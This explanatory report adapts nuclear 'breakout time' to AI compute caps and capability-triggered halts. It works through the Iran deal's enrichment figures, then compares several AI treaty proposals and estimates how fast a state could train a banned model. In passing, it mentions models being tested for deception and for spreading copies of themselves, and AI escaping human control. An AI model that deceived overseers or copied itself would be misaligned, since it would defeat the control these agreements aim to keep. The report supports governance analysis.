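# Breakout Time under AI Compute Caps and Capability-Triggered Halts

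## What breakout time means in nuclear arms control

In nuclear arms control, breakout time is how long a state would need to produce enough weapon-grade material for one nuclear bomb, counted from the moment it decides to break its commitments. The term became widely known in the 2010s, when the United States and five other powers negotiated limits on Iran's nuclear programme and politicians in Washington used breakout time as a main test of the result.

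Breakout time can also apply to international agreements on advanced artificial intelligence (AI), where the forbidden thing is a dangerous AI model and the raw material is computing power. One kind of agreement, a compute cap, limits the computing power that a party may use or hold. Another, a capability-triggered halt, allows development until someone finds a specified dangerous capability, and then requires development to stop. Without a clear idea of what the nuclear measure counts and leaves out, it is hard to say how much time each agreement would give the other parties to respond to a violation.

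Breakout time is the time required to produce enough weapon-grade uranium for one weapon. Olli Heinonen, a former senior safeguards official, gives this as the commonly accepted definition in The Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*. Weapon-grade uranium is more than 90% uranium-235 (U-235), the fissile isotope. Breakout time doesn't include the time needed to turn the uranium from a gas into metal, build an explosive charge around it and fit the weapon to a missile. One reason to leave out these steps is that producing the fissile material is the hardest part of making a bomb, as Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008) point out in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*.

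### One bomb's worth, and how often to look for it

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites, defines "enough for one weapon" as a "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material from which one cannot rule out that a state could make a nuclear explosive. For highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20% U-235, this is 25 kg of contained U-235, or just under 28 kg of uranium enriched to 90%. For plutonium, it is 8 kg.

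*The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) explains that a bomb can be made with less material than the significant quantity, which people often mistake for the minimum. It notes that the US Department of Energy works with 4 kg of plutonium, half the IAEA's figure. Breakout time is proportional to the quantity chosen. JINSA (2022), a Washington think tank on security policy, uses 20 kg of 90% enriched uranium, which makes its breakout time for Iran more than a quarter shorter than the IAEA's quantity would. Moore explains that the IAEA is slow to lower its quantities because it is chronically short of money, and halving the plutonium quantity would require inspections about twice as often.

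Inspection schedules are based on a related measure, conversion time. This is how long a state would need to turn a given material into metal bomb parts, assuming it already has the workshops and has built and tested everything else in the device. The IAEA estimates 7 to 10 days for highly enriched uranium metal, 1 to 3 weeks for pure uranium or plutonium compounds, 1 to 3 months for material in spent reactor fuel, and 3 to 12 months for uranium containing less than 20% uranium-235.

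The agency bases its timeliness goals, the target times for detecting a diversion, on these times. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2001) sets them at one month for plutonium and highly enriched uranium that has not been in a reactor, three months for the same materials once irradiated, and one year for low-enriched uranium. The agency may allow itself longer where it has concluded that a state has no undeclared nuclear activities. The goals match the times they are based on only loosely. A month is longer than 7 to 10 days, so a state with everything prepared could finish its metal parts between two inspections that both met the goal.

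### Why part-enriched uranium counts for so much

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% U-235. Gas centrifuges raise that share by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas at high speed, and engineers measure the effort in separative work units (SWU). Glaser (2008), in *Characteristics of the Gas Centrifuge for Uranium Enrichment*, gives the standard formula. A plant takes in F kilograms of feed and puts out P kilograms of product and W kilograms of depleted leftovers, called tails. With N as the fraction of U-235 in each stream:

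separative work = P × V(N of product) + W × V(N of tails) − F × V(N of feed)

V(N) = (2N − 1) × ln( N / (1 − N) )

The function V is chosen so that a machine's separative power does not depend on the mixture it is processing. By conservation of mass, F = P × (N of product − N of tails) / (N of feed − N of tails), and W = F − P. The formula gives about 5,360 SWU for one significant quantity at 90% enrichment, made from natural uranium with 0.3% U-235 left in the tails. Using partly enriched uranium as the feed shows how much of that work a state has already done. The last column of the table assumes a plant that does 4,400 SWU a year, about the capacity that the 2015 agreement left Iran.

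| Starting material | Uranium needed | Work already done | Work remaining | Time to one significant quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural (0.7%) | 6,060 kg | 0% | 5,360 SWU | 14.6 months |
| 3.67% | 740 kg | 64% | 1,920 SWU | 5.2 months |
| 20% | 126 kg | 90% | 510 SWU | 6 weeks |
| 60% | 42 kg | 98% | 126 SWU | 10 days |

Enriching natural uranium to 3.67%, the level used in power station fuel, takes almost two thirds of the work needed to reach 90%. This is because natural uranium has about 140 atoms of U-238 for every atom of U-235, and most of the work goes into removing the first hundred or so. At 3.67% there are 26 left, at 20% there are four, and at 60% there is less than one.

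These figures describe an ideal plant. A state in a hurry, with feed to spare, would leave more than 0.3% uranium-235 in its tails, which uses more uranium but takes less enrichment work and so shortens breakout. Breakout also takes longer in practice because centrifuges break and need rearranging for higher enrichment, and The Washington Institute's *Iranian Nuclear Breakout* warns that perfect performance is unlikely even without sabotage. Neither correction changes the general result that a state can lawfully hold several hundred kilograms of reactor fuel material, under inspection, and have already done most of the enrichment needed for a bomb.

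### How the 2015 agreement bought a year

According to JINSA, breakout time depends on the size of the stock of enriched uranium, its enrichment level, the number of centrifuges and their efficiency. The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), which Iran and six powers concluded in 2015, restricted all four. It has since served as a model for at least one proposed AI agreement.

According to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020), Iran was running more than 10,000 first-generation (IR-1) centrifuges before the interim deal of 2013. It had enough 3.67% uranium for half a dozen weapons if enriched further, and nearly a bomb's worth at 20%. Analysts put its breakout time at two to three months. Secretary of State John Kerry promised to lengthen that from "about two months" to "a minimum of a year", words that the Foreign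 Policy Research Institute's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015) quotes and criticises.

Under the JCPOA, for 15 years Iran could enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and keep no more than 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride at that level, which contains 203 kg of uranium. According to the Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations*, it could have 6,104 IR-1 centrifuges installed for ten years, with 5,060 of them enriching. The Obama administration estimated that these limits together gave a breakout time of twelve months.

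The formula makes it possible to check that estimate. The permitted stock covers 27% of the 740 kg in the table, and the rest of the bomb has to start from natural uranium, so the whole job comes to about 4,400 SWU. If 5,060 centrifuges take a year over it, each does roughly 0.87 SWU a year. Glaser calculates 2.5 for a machine of this type, but the IR-1 ran far below its theoretical capacity, and more than a decade of IAEA reports had made its real output fairly well known. Now give 10,000 machines of the same output all the 3.67% uranium they can use. They need 2.6 months, which falls inside the range that analysts gave before the deal. (The sum ignores the 20% stock, which would have shortened the time, and the rearranging of machines, which would have lengthened it.)

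No single limit would have been enough. A negotiator who secured only the one easiest to verify would have left Iran with a breakout time of six months at most. With 5,060 centrifuges and an unlimited stock of uranium enriched to 3.67%, breakout would have taken about five months, or six weeks if Iran could also have kept a bomb's worth enriched to 20%. With the stock limit in force but 10,000 centrifuges running, it would have taken six months.

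The one-year breakout time was also designed to be temporary. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* calculated that even if Iran complied fully, its breakout time would fall to about ten weeks starting in year 13, as the deal's limits expired, and to less than three weeks by year 16.

### From a year to a week, and then to no estimate

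President Trump announced the US withdrawal from the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018, and from 2019 Iran exceeded the deal's limits one after another, notifying the IAEA in advance. By June 2020 it held 1,088 kg of uranium enriched to between 2% and 4.5%. The Arms Control Association reports that estimates of its breakout time then ranged from three to six months. Iran later enriched uranium to 60%. According to NDTV, its enriched stockpile was 5.5 tonnes in February 2024, while the deal allowed 203 kg.

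The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, collects the later official estimates of Iran's breakout time. In March 2022, a State Department official put it at as little as one week. In May 2025, the Defense Intelligence Agency judged it "probably less than one week". These estimates fit the last row of the table, since Iran by then had more and better centrifuges than the JCPOA allowed. Even if Iran returned to the JCPOA limits, State Department officials expected a breakout time of less than a year, short of the old margin, because Iran had learned to run more advanced centrifuges and would keep that knowledge.

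In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants, and the IAEA withdrew its inspectors. Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* reports that the UN reimposed its sanctions that September. A second round of strikes began in February 2026. The Congressional Research Service's update of 13 October 2026 gives no current figure for Iran's breakout time.

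US agencies estimate that Iran would need nine months to a year to build a finished weapon, up from three to six months before the 2025 strikes, according to *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear programme, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report published in The Straits Times that spring. The "one week" figure from May 2025 does not measure the time to a finished weapon, so comparing it with the newer estimate would make the bombing look far more effective than the agencies think it was.

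Inspectors can no longer verify the inputs needed to estimate Iran's nuclear breakout time. They cannot confirm the location or condition of 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, or the whereabouts of another 8,599.6 kg enriched to lower levels (The Business Times, *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, 2026). At 42 kg per bomb, the 60% stock would be enough for ten bombs, which matches the IAEA's count. The agency has never inspected an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025, and does not know exactly where it is (The Times of Israel, *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*, 2026). On 18 November 2026, the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said that Iran had provided neither information about its declared material nor access to it since the June 2025 war (JNS, *IAEA chief says Iran hasn't disclosed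 information on nuclear material*, 2026).

US and Iranian officials say that enrichment has not resumed. If Iran has no working centrifuges and cannot reach the stock, breakout could take a very long time. But about 1,700 of the old IR-1 centrifuges, or far fewer of a better type, could do 126 SWU of work in a month. If Iran has the stock and one surviving hall of centrifuges, it would need weeks. Outsiders cannot currently tell which case is closer to the truth.

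### Open and secret breakout, and latency

Glaser defines breakout as production for weapons "as rapidly as possible, without making efforts to conceal intentions or actions". This is overt breakout, in which a state expels inspectors and uses its declared plants to make weapon-grade uranium. Covert breakout, or "sneakout", uses secret sites or diverts material quietly. The JCPOA's one-year breakout figure assumed overt production at declared facilities, although the US government thought Iran more likely to use covert ones, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Service adds that neither Washington nor the IAEA has publicly described evidence of covert production. A study reported in the International Business Times article *Iran can Make Uranium for Nuclear Bomb in Just One Month* found that a covert plant could produce the uranium for a bomb in one to two weeks under ideal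 conditions.

How much of the breakout time the other side can use depends on whether the breakout is overt or covert. In an overt breakout, the other side knows on the first day and has nearly the whole period to respond. In a covert one, it loses the detection delay, which is the time between the start of the violation and its discovery. If it discovers a twelve-month breakout after ten months, it has two months left. A one-week breakout under monthly inspections may leave no time to respond, so it was fortunate that IAEA inspectors were in Iran's plants almost daily before June 2025.

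In practice, a state can use both declared and secret sites to make a bomb. The IAEA's example of such a path starts with declared spent fuel, moves to undeclared reprocessing at a declared plant, and ends at a secret site. Limits on declared stock therefore also help against secret plants. A secret plant that starts with natural uranium must do more than forty times as much enrichment work as one that starts with stolen uranium enriched to 60%, so it must be that much larger or run that much longer undetected.

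Nuclear latency is a broader idea than breakout time and is not measured in time. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability* (2026) describes it as a country's underlying capacity to build nuclear weapons, a spectrum of technologies and skills on which scholars have not agreed on a threshold. A country with a uranium mine and a research reactor is near the bottom, while one with large enrichment plants, experience with the relevant explosives and suitable missiles is near the top. An agreement can lengthen breakout time within months by shipping out uranium and disconnecting centrifuges, but this barely reduces latency because the country's engineers keep their knowledge.

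### What the number is for

Critics object that breakout time covers only the time needed to produce material for a bomb, when people want to know how long a state would need to build one. The International Crisis Group estimates that the remaining steps would take another 6 to 18 months. The Arms Control Association adds that one untested bomb is a poor deterrent, so a state willing to face the consequences would probably want several, which would take longer. Breakout time also does not show whether a state intends to build a bomb. In 2019 and 2020 Iran's breakout time fell by half or more while its political calculations seemed not to change. In 2025 US intelligence stated that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon, while estimating that it could produce the material for one in less than a week.

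Defenders of breakout time can grant nearly all of these criticisms, since they wanted a planning margin rather than a forecast. A State Department official described breakout to the Congressional Research Service as "a useful metric to help quantify" negotiating goals. JINSA similarly argues that if breakout time falls below about two months, the United States and its partners could struggle to detect a dash for the bomb and respond effectively. That argument depends on how fast governments can act, so it holds whatever Iran's leaders intend. But it does not answer the Arms Control Association's worry that politicians will use a short breakout time to argue for a military strike. That worry looks stronger after 2025 than it did in 2020.

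Breakout time covers producing the material for a bomb but not building the weapon. When the JCPOA was new, this omission mattered little. US intelligence thought Iran would need about a year for the weapon work and could do it while enriching, so the time to a bomb was also about a year. By 2022 the material would take a week and the weapon work still about a year, so anyone who took breakout time for the time to a bomb was wrong by a factor of fifty. The argument for still measuring only the material is that inspectors can count centrifuges and weigh uranium, whereas warhead work needs only small, hidden sites and might go unnoticed until a test. Other governments therefore could not count on detecting the weapon work during the extra year.

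## What each kind of agreement lets a state keep

An AI programme's breakout time depends on what a state lawfully has just before it violates an agreement, including chips, data centres, trained models, skilled staff and unpublished research. Iran's breakout time similarly depended on the centrifuges and uranium that the 2015 deal let it keep.

A current AI model consists mainly of its weights, billions of numbers that determine how it responds to an input. Training is the computation that sets these numbers. It begins with pre-training, in which the model learns general patterns from very large datasets, and continues with post-training, which adjusts the weights for particular tasks or behaviour. Inference is running the finished model to answer questions or do work, and it leaves the weights unchanged. The weights are stored as a computer file, so anyone with a copy and enough chips can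 run the model without training it again.

Engineers measure a training run by the total number of arithmetic operations it takes, in FLOP (floating-point operations), and chips by their speed. One H100-equivalent (H100e) is the speed of a single Nvidia H100, an AI processor that does 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision.

### The MIRI draft

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that expects catastrophe if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. In November 2025 its Technical Governance Team published a draft treaty built around a compute cap. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI capable enough to plan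 and carry out the destruction of humanity.

The draft bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Before a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer must submit its code, its data and a FLOP estimate, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing. The run may use only techniques on an approved list. Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no permission. Post-training is capped at 10^23 FLOP, and any further training of a model that predates the agreement counts as post-training. The coalition's technical body can make exceptions for uses it considers safe, such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

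Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but they limit training compute because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. They chose 10^24 FLOP because they expect models trained with that much compute to be safe with current algorithms, with some margin for better algorithms. Developers already exceed this limit. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. According to MIRI's *Summary*, about 30 models had passed 10^25 FLOP by 2025, starting with OpenAI's GPT-4.

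Some arms control treaties have set limits below what states already had. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made the naval powers scrap dozens of capital ships. The MIRI draft doesn't make parties give up existing models, because the weights of many large models are already public and a ban on using them would not work. Parties may keep running these models, and the 10^23 limit only restricts how far anyone can modify them. The models are a little like Iran's reactor-grade uranium, since a state that holds them lawfully has already done much of the work needed for breakout.

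The lowest threshold fits with a rule that each party must place every cluster above 16 H100e in a declared facility that inspectors monitor. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares them to the computing cluster of a well-funded university lab. At 8-bit precision and half their theoretical speed, they would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Someone with a small private cluster can therefore train for a week without supervision, but a banned run would be impractical.

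A smaller cluster limit would give more protection if inspectors could enforce it. Scher and colleagues think that a site with 100,000 chips is easy to find and one with 10,000 probably is too. They are unsure about 1,000 chips and expect detection to become quite difficult below 100. A limit of 16 is already well below that. They describe all their numbers as best guesses, which the technical body could revise.

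Parties have 120 days to register their clusters and consolidate them at declared sites. They must register the location, type and quantity of the chips, and serial numbers where available. Large data centres can stay where they are, under private ownership. Owners of smaller clusters may have to move their chips into a larger facility and use them remotely. The chips can keep running existing AI services as long as inspectors can verify that nobody is using them for banned training. One method is to connect the chips with slow network cables, since training with 2025 algorithms needs much faster links between chips than inference does. If inspectors cannot get enough assurance, the chips must be switched off.

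The draft also restricts research, because better methods would let a developer build a more capable model within the same limit. The restrictions cover major improvements in training general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across unmonitored sites, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. The technical body would prohibit some of this work and monitor the rest. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted.

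A state would keep its researchers, though many of them would need different work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to building frontier models. Inspectors could interview such people and monitor where they work. The research articles don't require a company to give up unpublished methods it developed before the agreement. To use one in a run above 10^22 FLOP, the company would have to disclose the code and get the method onto the approved list. A government planning to break the agreement would still have the researchers and their knowledge, just as Iran kept its engineers' experience with advanced centrifuges.

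### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

The Existential Risk Observatory, another nonprofit, proposed a capability-triggered halt in TIME magazine in 2024. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* calls for countries to agree to "halt any potentially unsafe training" once AI comes too close to escaping human control. The idea builds on "if-then commitments", which Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and other researchers recommended in the journal *Science* that year. Parties to such a commitment agree in advance what they will do if someone finds a specified dangerous capability in an advanced model.

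The Observatory offered this as an alternative to an immediate global pause, which it thought many people would find politically unacceptable while human-level AI might still be a long way off. This alternative would not affect current models or future systems built for a single task. Companies could also keep developing more general AI if they showed a regulator that the risk of losing control was below, say, 0.002% a year.

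*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) followed in March 2025 with a fuller version. It also uses a compute threshold, but crossing it only starts an audit. The AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models, set the threshold. Above it, the institutes or other public bodies examine a model at intervals during its development, with some access to its inner workings. They may also require the developer to document a case that the model is safe. Separate audits cover the developer's information security and risk management. If the institutes conclude that the model poses an unacceptable risk, the governments that signed the treaty must ensure that its development pauses.

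The trigger is therefore a judgement about risk and isn't tied to a fixed test score or list of capabilities. The risk can come from loss of control, other malfunctions or malicious use, which makes the trigger broader than the one in TIME. Some of the other proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review are more specific. Alaga and Schuett's scheme for coordinated pausing, for example, relies on tests for dangerous capabilities, which might include cyber-attack, deception and a model's ability to spread copies of itself. A framework convention proposed by Cass-Beggs and colleagues would prohibit development above an "unacceptable risk" threshold until adequate safety and control mechanisms exist.

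The treaty does not make clear who bears the burden of proof. The institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which would put the burden on the developer. But governments have to act only if the institutes determine that it does pose one, which puts the burden on the institutes. If an institute cannot tell whether a model poses such a risk, it would have to stop the model under the first rule but could let it continue under the second. The provisions also contain no procedure for resolving disagreements between the American and Chinese institutes, whereas under the MIRI draft either country's inspectors can block a run.

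Such uncertainty is likely with current tests. Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK's institute as saying that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe. They also report researcher Luca Righetti's argument that failing a test for a dangerous capability is good evidence that a model is safe, while passing is weaker evidence that it is dangerous. For instance, a model that answers biology questions well may still be unable to help an amateur make a weapon. Righetti proposes designing tests whose results would persuade policymakers, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a bioweapon with a model's help.

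The TIME proposal would halt all potentially unsafe training in a country, while the 2025 version pauses only the development of the particular model that the institutes find too risky. A company could then work on another model until the institutes objected to that one too. Neither version requires anyone to delete weights or give up chips.

One reader of the original proposal on the forum LessWrong called this a "race to the brink" in the hope of being able to stop. Scher and colleagues give a more specific reason for stopping early. Once a model exists that could cause a catastrophe through inference alone, an agreement has to control inference as well as training. Inspectors would find it much harder to check what an existing model is doing than whether someone is training a new one.

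### What a compliant party has

Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, developers that submit to the audits may lawfully train above the threshold until the institutes order a pause. A party can violate the halt only after that order. The fair comparison is therefore between a state complying with the MIRI draft and one complying with the Conditional AI Safety Treaty during a pause.

| | MIRI draft | Conditional AI Safety Treaty, after the trigger |
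|---|---|---|
| Chips | No fixed limit on the total; clusters above 16 H100e must be in declared facilities | No limit; authorities track sales and transfers |
| Data centres | Any size, under continuous monitoring | Any size, open to inspection |
| Existing models | Inference allowed; post-training up to 10^23 FLOP | No duty to delete any, including the one that fired the trigger |
| New training | Up to 10^24 FLOP, with approval needed above 10^22 | The risky model must pause; others may continue if the institutes accept them |
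| Staff | Free to do permitted work; inspectors may interview them | No restriction |
| Research | Restrictions on general AI methods and AI chips; most applied work free | No restriction |
| Unpublished methods | No duty to surrender them, but large runs need approved techniques | No duty to surrender them and no list of approved techniques |

Both agreements let a state own many chips, but they differ much more over models and research. Under the MIRI draft, a state's most capable models would mostly date from before the agreement, and work on better general methods would be largely illegal. Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, a state could keep the weights of a model that official testers have just judged too risky to develop further, along with every improvement in methods made by then. How close that model is to what the treaty prohibits depends on the safety margin the testers allow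 when they call the halt.

### Run caps and stock caps

A compute cap can be a run cap, which limits the FLOP used to train one model, or a stock cap, which limits the chips a party may hold or operate. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a review of ways to enforce AI agreements, notes that a compute threshold can refer to either a total amount of computation or processing speed. The MIRI draft's main limits are run caps. Its 16 H100e rule determines which clusters need monitoring, and a party may own any number of monitored clusters.

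A state could break out much faster under a run cap than under a stock cap. On MIRI's assumptions about precision and efficiency, a data centre with 100,000 H100e could do 10^24 operations, the legal limit for a run, in less than three hours, and 10^26 in 12 days. If a stock cap had left the same state with only 1,000 H100e, the larger run would take more than three years. These estimates ignore hardware failures and the time needed to replace slow network cables, both of which would delay a real violator. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips. A run cap would leave nearly all of them available for inference.

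A stock cap does not restrict what a party does with the chips it keeps. Given enough time, a state could train a large model on a small stock without breaking the cap. An agreement that needs to prevent this would have to combine a stock cap with limits on how the chips are used.

Scher and colleagues considered having the world decommission its AI chips and the factories that make them. They write that a country that wanted to break out might then need a decade or more to rebuild the infrastructure. They decided against this because people would lose the benefits of existing AI, and because they think inspectors can track chips and verify how their owners use them. They accepted a shorter breakout time so that countries would give up less, and they rely on monitoring and enforcement to compensate.

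The draft would let its governing council limit how many AI chips are made each year, specifically to prevent a build-up that would allow rapid breakout. At first, the council's only members would be the United States and China, and it would decide by consensus, so either could block the limit. The limit would not remove chips already in use.

Limits of this kind are rare. Of the eight proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven include a registry of chip locations and only two include a cap on chip production. Most of these proposals would therefore let governments know where the chips are without reducing their number, which is closer to inspecting Iran's centrifuges than to disconnecting them.

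According to MIRI, the draft's exit clause requires a state to give 12 months' notice before it withdraws, and during that year the coalition can take steps to ensure that the state does not keep the capacity to build superintelligence. This would help only if a government leaves by the rules, since one that breaks them gives no notice and starts with all its chips.

### Agreements that are hard to classify

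The MIRI draft is mainly a compute cap, since it bans runs above 10^24 FLOP whatever the model can do. It also contains a small capability trigger, which lets the technical body pause an approved run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP if monitoring reveals worrying capabilities. For breakout, it matters more that the draft limits the size of runs but sets no fixed limit on how much computing power a state can hold. A state planning to violate it would have far more computing power than the name "compute cap" suggests.

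A treaty could also combine a capability trigger with a freeze on chips. If the freeze started at signing, the parties would be under a stock cap from then on, even though they could train models freely until the trigger fired. If it started only when the trigger fired, they would keep everything they had built by then, so each would have a reason to build as much as possible beforehand. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty has no chip freeze, so its parties could keep adding chips during a pause.

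Plan A, from *AI 2040* by the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, is the most awkward case. It is a recommendation written as a year-by-year scenario, and *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by a contributor, explains how it would work. The United States and China find almost all existing AI chips and move them to licensed data centres that each side can audit, much as in the MIRI draft. Factories keep making chips and send them to the same sites. Companies train increasingly capable models under a shared capability ceiling, which the two governments raise together. In the mid-2030s they pause at roughly the level of the most brilliant humans and use those models to work on making more powerful AI safe.

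One argument for this approach is that a crude compute cap also slows safety research. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* gives one team member's personal estimates of the chance of a great future: 95% after ten years of a well-executed Plan A, 50% after ten years of uniform slowdown under harsh compute caps with no exemption for safety work, and 20% with no slowdown. The comparison is biased toward Plan A because it assumes that governments execute the plan well and the compute caps crudely.

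Plan A and the MIRI draft both use registers and audited data centres, but in terms of breakout, Plan A belongs with the capability-triggered halts. This is because each country would start the pause with models right at the agreed ceiling and far more chips than when it signed.

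## How to calculate the breakout time of an AI programme

A nuclear breakout estimate divides the enrichment work still to do by the work the centrifuges can do in a year. An AI estimate can use the same division, with FLOP in place of enrichment work and chips in place of centrifuges, but this gives only the time for the training run. A government that breaks an agreement also has to obtain or divert chips, prepare data and code, post-train the model and test it.

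breakout time = longer of (chips, data and code) + training + post-training + final tests

Different people can work on the chips and on the data and code at the same time, so only the slower of the two counts towards the breakout time. The later steps mostly have to happen one after another. Developers can test unfinished versions during training and rehearse post-training on a smaller model, but the last rounds of testing and post-training need the finished model.

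### Chips, data and code

In an overt breakout, a state can use chips that are already in working data centres. It may first have to reverse the agreement's restrictions on them, for example by replacing the slow network cables that the MIRI draft uses to prevent training. When Epoch AI estimates when new data centres will start operating, it allows 150 days after the roof is finished for fitting out the interior, installing racks and connecting the network. Recabling a working site is only part of that work, so it would probably take less time.

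A state without enough data centres has to build them. Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) lists the fastest frontier build so far at about four months and the fastest planned build for a gigawatt site at 12 months. Most large sites take longer. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) gives a range from just over a year to about 3.6 years. A state that starts with its chips installed and running therefore saves months or years.

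A shortage of data could also delay a very large run. Engineers estimate training compute as 6 × parameters × tokens, where parameters are the numbers that make up the weights and tokens are the fragments of text that the model learns from. A model with 3 trillion parameters would train on about 56 trillion tokens in a run of 10^27 FLOP. Rahman (2026) notes in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that large illicit runs could need tens of trillions of unique tokens, more than developers have assembled from the open web. A state could reuse its data, but the model would learn less from each repetition.

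A company that has already trained a frontier model lawfully will have most of the data and code it needs. The IAEA assumes in its conversion times that a state has prepared everything except the nuclear material. A cautious estimate of AI breakout time would likewise include no time for preparing data and code.

### The training run

training time = required FLOP ÷ (chips × FLOP per second per chip × utilisation)

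Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that goes into useful work. Chips lose the rest while they wait for data or for each other. The required FLOP covers only the computation that remains, so a state that can build on an existing model needs less.

At 16-bit precision and about 40% utilisation, an H100 does 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second. Meta's training of Llama 3.1-405B, which took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP on 16,384 H100s, provides a check on this figure. The formula gives 67 days for that run. Rahman cites Meta's record of hardware failures over 54 days of the training, so the formula is about right, or slightly overestimates the time if those 54 days were the whole run.

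Suppose a dangerous model takes 10^27 FLOP to train, an illustrative figure about 15 times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5. Dividing by 4 × 10^14 gives 2.5 trillion chip-seconds, or about 29 million H100e-days. The table shows how long the run would take with different numbers of chips, both for this requirement and for requirements ten times smaller and larger.

| Chips (H100e) | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 10^28 FLOP |
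|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 290 days | 7.9 years | 79 years |
| 100,000 | 29 days | 290 days | 7.9 years |
| 1 million | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |
| 5 million | 14 hours | 6 days | 58 days |

Ten thousand H100e need roughly 10 megawatts of power, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. The largest single sites have about a million H100e. Epoch AI estimated Meta's Prometheus data centre at 760,000 in May 2026 and projected that the Colossus 2 data centre would reach 1.1 million that July. No site on its list is due to reach 5 million by 2028, so a state would have to link several sites for the fastest runs in the table.

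Breakout time also depends on the speed assumed for each chip. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit precision and 50% utilisation, which makes each chip about two and a half times as fast as in the table. On their assumptions, 100,000 H100e would finish the 10^27 run in 117 days instead of 290. Changing the required FLOP tenfold has a much larger effect.

Breakout time also includes the steps before and after training. Suppose a state needs 30 days to reconnect its chips, prepares its data and code in the meantime, and spends 30 days on post-training and tests. These durations are guesses, chosen to show the effect of the other steps. At 10^27 FLOP, breakout would then take 350 days with 100,000 chips, 89 days with 1 million and 66 days with 5 million. Going from 1 million chips to 5 million makes training five times faster but shortens breakout time by only about a quarter.

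### What more chips cannot shorten

The formula assumes that doubling the number of chips halves the training time. This stops being true for very large clusters because some of the work has to happen in order. Chips process a batch of examples, update the weights, and only then start the next batch. Within each batch, the data has to pass through the model's layers one after another. Extra chips can share the work on a batch or a layer, but they can't start a step that depends on an unfinished one.

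Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) built a theoretical model of these delays in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*. They found that, for a three-month training run, utilisation starts to fall noticeably above about 10^28 FLOP, and runs above about 10^31 FLOP are impossible. They say larger batches, or models with fewer and wider layers, could raise these limits, but warn that both may be difficult in practice.

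At the speed used in the table, a 10^28 FLOP run would need about 3.2 million H100e to finish in three months. The table's six-day run uses more chips than that for a tenth of the compute, so utilisation would probably be below 40% and the run would take longer than six days. The 14-hour figure is even less realistic.

Hardware failures also become more frequent as clusters grow. Meta recorded 419 in those 54 days, or about one for every 50,000 hours of chip time. At that rate, a cluster of a million chips would have a failure every three minutes. Developers regularly save the unfinished model so they can resume from the last copy, but the interruptions still reduce utilisation.

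Post-training has a similar problem. Much of it now uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever worked. In the simplest version, every attempt in a round must finish before the weights change, so the longest attempt sets the length of the round, as the engineering blog post *Asynchronous RL for Reasoning Models* explains. If the longest attempt in each round takes a day, 30 rounds take a month, however many chips the state has. Developers can update the weights without waiting, but some attempts then come from an outdated version of the model, which the standard method doesn't account for.

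More chips can generate more attempts at once, but they don't make a single long attempt much shorter. This matters more as developers train models for longer tasks. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* calculates that training on the longest chains of reasoning may yield less than one bit of information for every 10,000 tokens the model generates. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2026) argues that some problems, including mathematical reasoning and physical simulation, inherently need steps that depend on one another. If the dangerous capability involves weeks of autonomous work, training and testing it could take a long time even for a state with millions of chips.

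Post-training may be less of an obstacle, since Rahman says that improving a model's reasoning and coding is relatively easy once someone has pre-trained a large model. But Rahman is comparing how hard pre-training and post-training are to spread across many small sites, and doesn't estimate how long post-training takes. A state could also get its model sooner by skipping most of the testing, but it might then not know whether the model could do what the government wanted.

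### The longest useful training run

Some of the runs in the table would take years. A government would usually be unwise to start one of these, because chips and methods improve, so a run that starts later can overtake it.

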